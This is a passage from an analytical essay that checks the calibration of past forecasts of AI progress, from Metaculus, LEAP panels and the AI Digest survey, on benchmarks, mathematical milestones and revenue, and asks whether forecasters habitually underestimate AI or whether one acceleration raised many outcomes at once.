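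These probabilities also reflect the wording of the questions. The Metaculus version requires an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Some LEAP panelists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because the prize can't be awarded until at least two years after publication. Their forecasts depended on how long mathematicians take to give recognition as well as on AI progress, so their whole miss shouldn't be counted as a misjudgement of AI.

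Forecasters did not underestimate AI on every mathematical question. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* asked how many problems on a list of unsolved problems would be shown as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. The 118 forecasters gave 29.3% to two and 8.1% to more than two. The answer was one or none, which they had thought most likely. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of open problems that were more important. A forecaster who would have looked well calibrated in May might have looked far too low if the deadline had been October.

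### A coarse rank table

The table shows the probability each forecast gave to a lower score than the actual one, or to a later date than the actual one for the two mathematical milestones. A high number means AI did better or became more prominent than the forecasters expected. The table counts the Navier–Stokes solution as correct and includes the earlier Humanity's Last Exam question.

| Outcome | Forecasters | Probability of a lower or later result |
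|---|---|---|
| MATH, MMLU, QuALITY | Superforecasters, 2022 | 91%, 93%, 80% |
| MATH, MMLU, QuALITY | Experts, 2022 | 79%, 75%, 57% |
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 98% and 91% |
| RE-Bench, Cybench, OSWorld, FrontierMath, revenue | AI Digest survey | Above 50% |
| SWE-bench Verified, public concern | AI Digest survey | Below 50% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025 | Metaculus | Below 25% |
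| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | LEAP experts | 50% to 75% |
| Work hours, end of 2025 | LEAP experts | 50% to 75% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | LEAP experts | Above 50% |
| Millennium Prize Problem | LEAP experts | At least 90% |

If FrontierMath is counted once, using the AI Digest median, 12 of the 15 outcomes are on the high side. If the medians were correct and the outcomes independent, the probability of 12 or more on the high side would be 1.8%. If a common factor instead gave the outcomes a correlation of 0.5, every count from 0 to 15 would be equally likely, so the probability would be 4/16, or 25%. The actual probability is probably between these two, because the forecasts come from different years but cover overlapping periods.

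As with milestone dates, the count contains too many fast outcomes, because progress can exceed a 2027 forecast in 2026 but cannot be shown to fall short of it until the deadline. This affects three of the 15 (LiveCodeBench Pro, the Millennium Prize Problem and the olympiad medal). Without them, nine of 12 are on the high side, which has a probability of 7.3% if the outcomes are independent and 31% with the common factor.

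Most of the large misses in the table are on one side, and several outcomes are well inside the forecast range, whereas forecasts that were too narrow would put too many outcomes in both tails. The superforecasters of 2022 are the clearest case. Their four percentiles are all between 80% and 98%, so they vary very little around their average. Judged by that variance alone, the forecasts would seem far too wide, but their obvious fault is that they were too low. The table therefore suggests a shift in one direction more than a lack of width, although it doesn't show whether the shift will last.

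### Slow forecasters or a fast period?

One explanation is that forecasters habitually underestimate the pace of AI progress. The evidence is that the 2022 forecasts were too low, and so were many of LEAP's three years later, even though LEAP's experts could look back on the earlier misses. Todd describes two mistakes that would produce this pattern. He thought the faster trend that began in 2024 might return to the older one, so he put his forecasts halfway between the two. He also measured gains in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can reflect as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

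In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the others but did not score better. They averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those with later dates, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This is a rough check on whether the problem was a general reluctance to believe in rapid progress. If it were, the most bullish respondents should have scored best. A very bullish crowd was also close to right on several benchmarks, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. The evidence covers only one year, and it does not rule out that less bullish panels such as LEAP's habitually underestimated the pace of progress.

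The other explanation is that one acceleration raised many outcomes at once. Models that reason at length before answering did better at mathematics, programming and computer use at the same time, and better products then brought in more revenue. As the common-factor model showed, even a calibrated panel would then look biased. If so, Todd's halfway forecasts were a sensible response to uncertainty about the trend, and the trend happened to continue.

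A single acceleration after 2024 cannot explain all the surprises, however. One of LEAP's panelists pointed out that MATH scores had already risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023, so most of the surprise on MATH came before 2024. There must have been at least two periods of unexpectedly fast progress, or one long one. If there were two independent periods and the forecasts were unbiased, progress would be faster than forecast in both a quarter of the time. That is some reason to suspect a lasting bias, but a much weaker one than the number of individual misses suggests.

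I therefore put moderate weight on the explanation that forecasters habitually underestimate AI progress, especially for forecasts made several years ahead by panels that were not particularly bullish. Outcomes from a year of slow progress would separate the two explanations better than more benchmarks from 2026. If a panel's forecasts for that year were too high by about as much as its forecasts are now too low, the case for a lasting bias would be weak.

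### What a wider pool would have repaired

Widening a distribution around its median moves outcomes closer to the centre of the distribution but leaves them on the same side. If each of the 2022 superforecasters' forecasts was normal, multiplying every standard deviation by about 1.5 would have made their typical error equal to one standard deviation, as it should be. But the medians would have been just as far from the outcomes, and all four outcomes would still have been in the top 30% of the widened distributions.

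Widening a forecast to cover a larger miss leads to absurd results. The LEAP experts' forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2027 had quartiles of 38%, 55% and 70%. Widening it to put a score of 94% at the upper quartile would mean multiplying both quartiles' distances from the median by 2.6. The lower quartile would then be 11%, although AI had already scored 19% and a best score cannot fall. A sensible correction would have moved the median up and lengthened only the upper tail.

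For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent of widening is to move probabilities towards 50%. Halving the log odds would have raised the superforecasters' 2.3% for an olympiad gold medal to 13%, and LEAP's 10% for a Millennium Prize Problem to 25%. Both changes would have improved the scores. But the same adjustment would have worsened the 2022 tournament's many forecasts for unlikely events that did not happen.

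An upward shift would have improved the forecasts of Cybench and revenue but worsened those of SWE-bench Verified, public concern and Humanity's Last Exam. Neither adjustment would have fixed the outdated baselines for revenue and work hours. That required someone to check the starting figures, which would have improved every panelist's forecast.

If a common acceleration was the main cause, each distribution may have needed only modest widening. The panels did not estimate how likely outcomes were to miss the forecasts in the same direction across questions. Two results that each have a 10% chance will both happen 1% of the time if they are independent, but 3.2% of the time if their correlation is 0.5, and the difference grows with each added question. A reader who plans for AI to be ahead of the forecast on one benchmark, but not on mathematics, programming and revenue together, will underestimate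 the risk even if every published distribution has the right width. Panels could measure this by asking for some conditional forecasts, such as revenue if FrontierMath scores reached the top quarter of the forecast.
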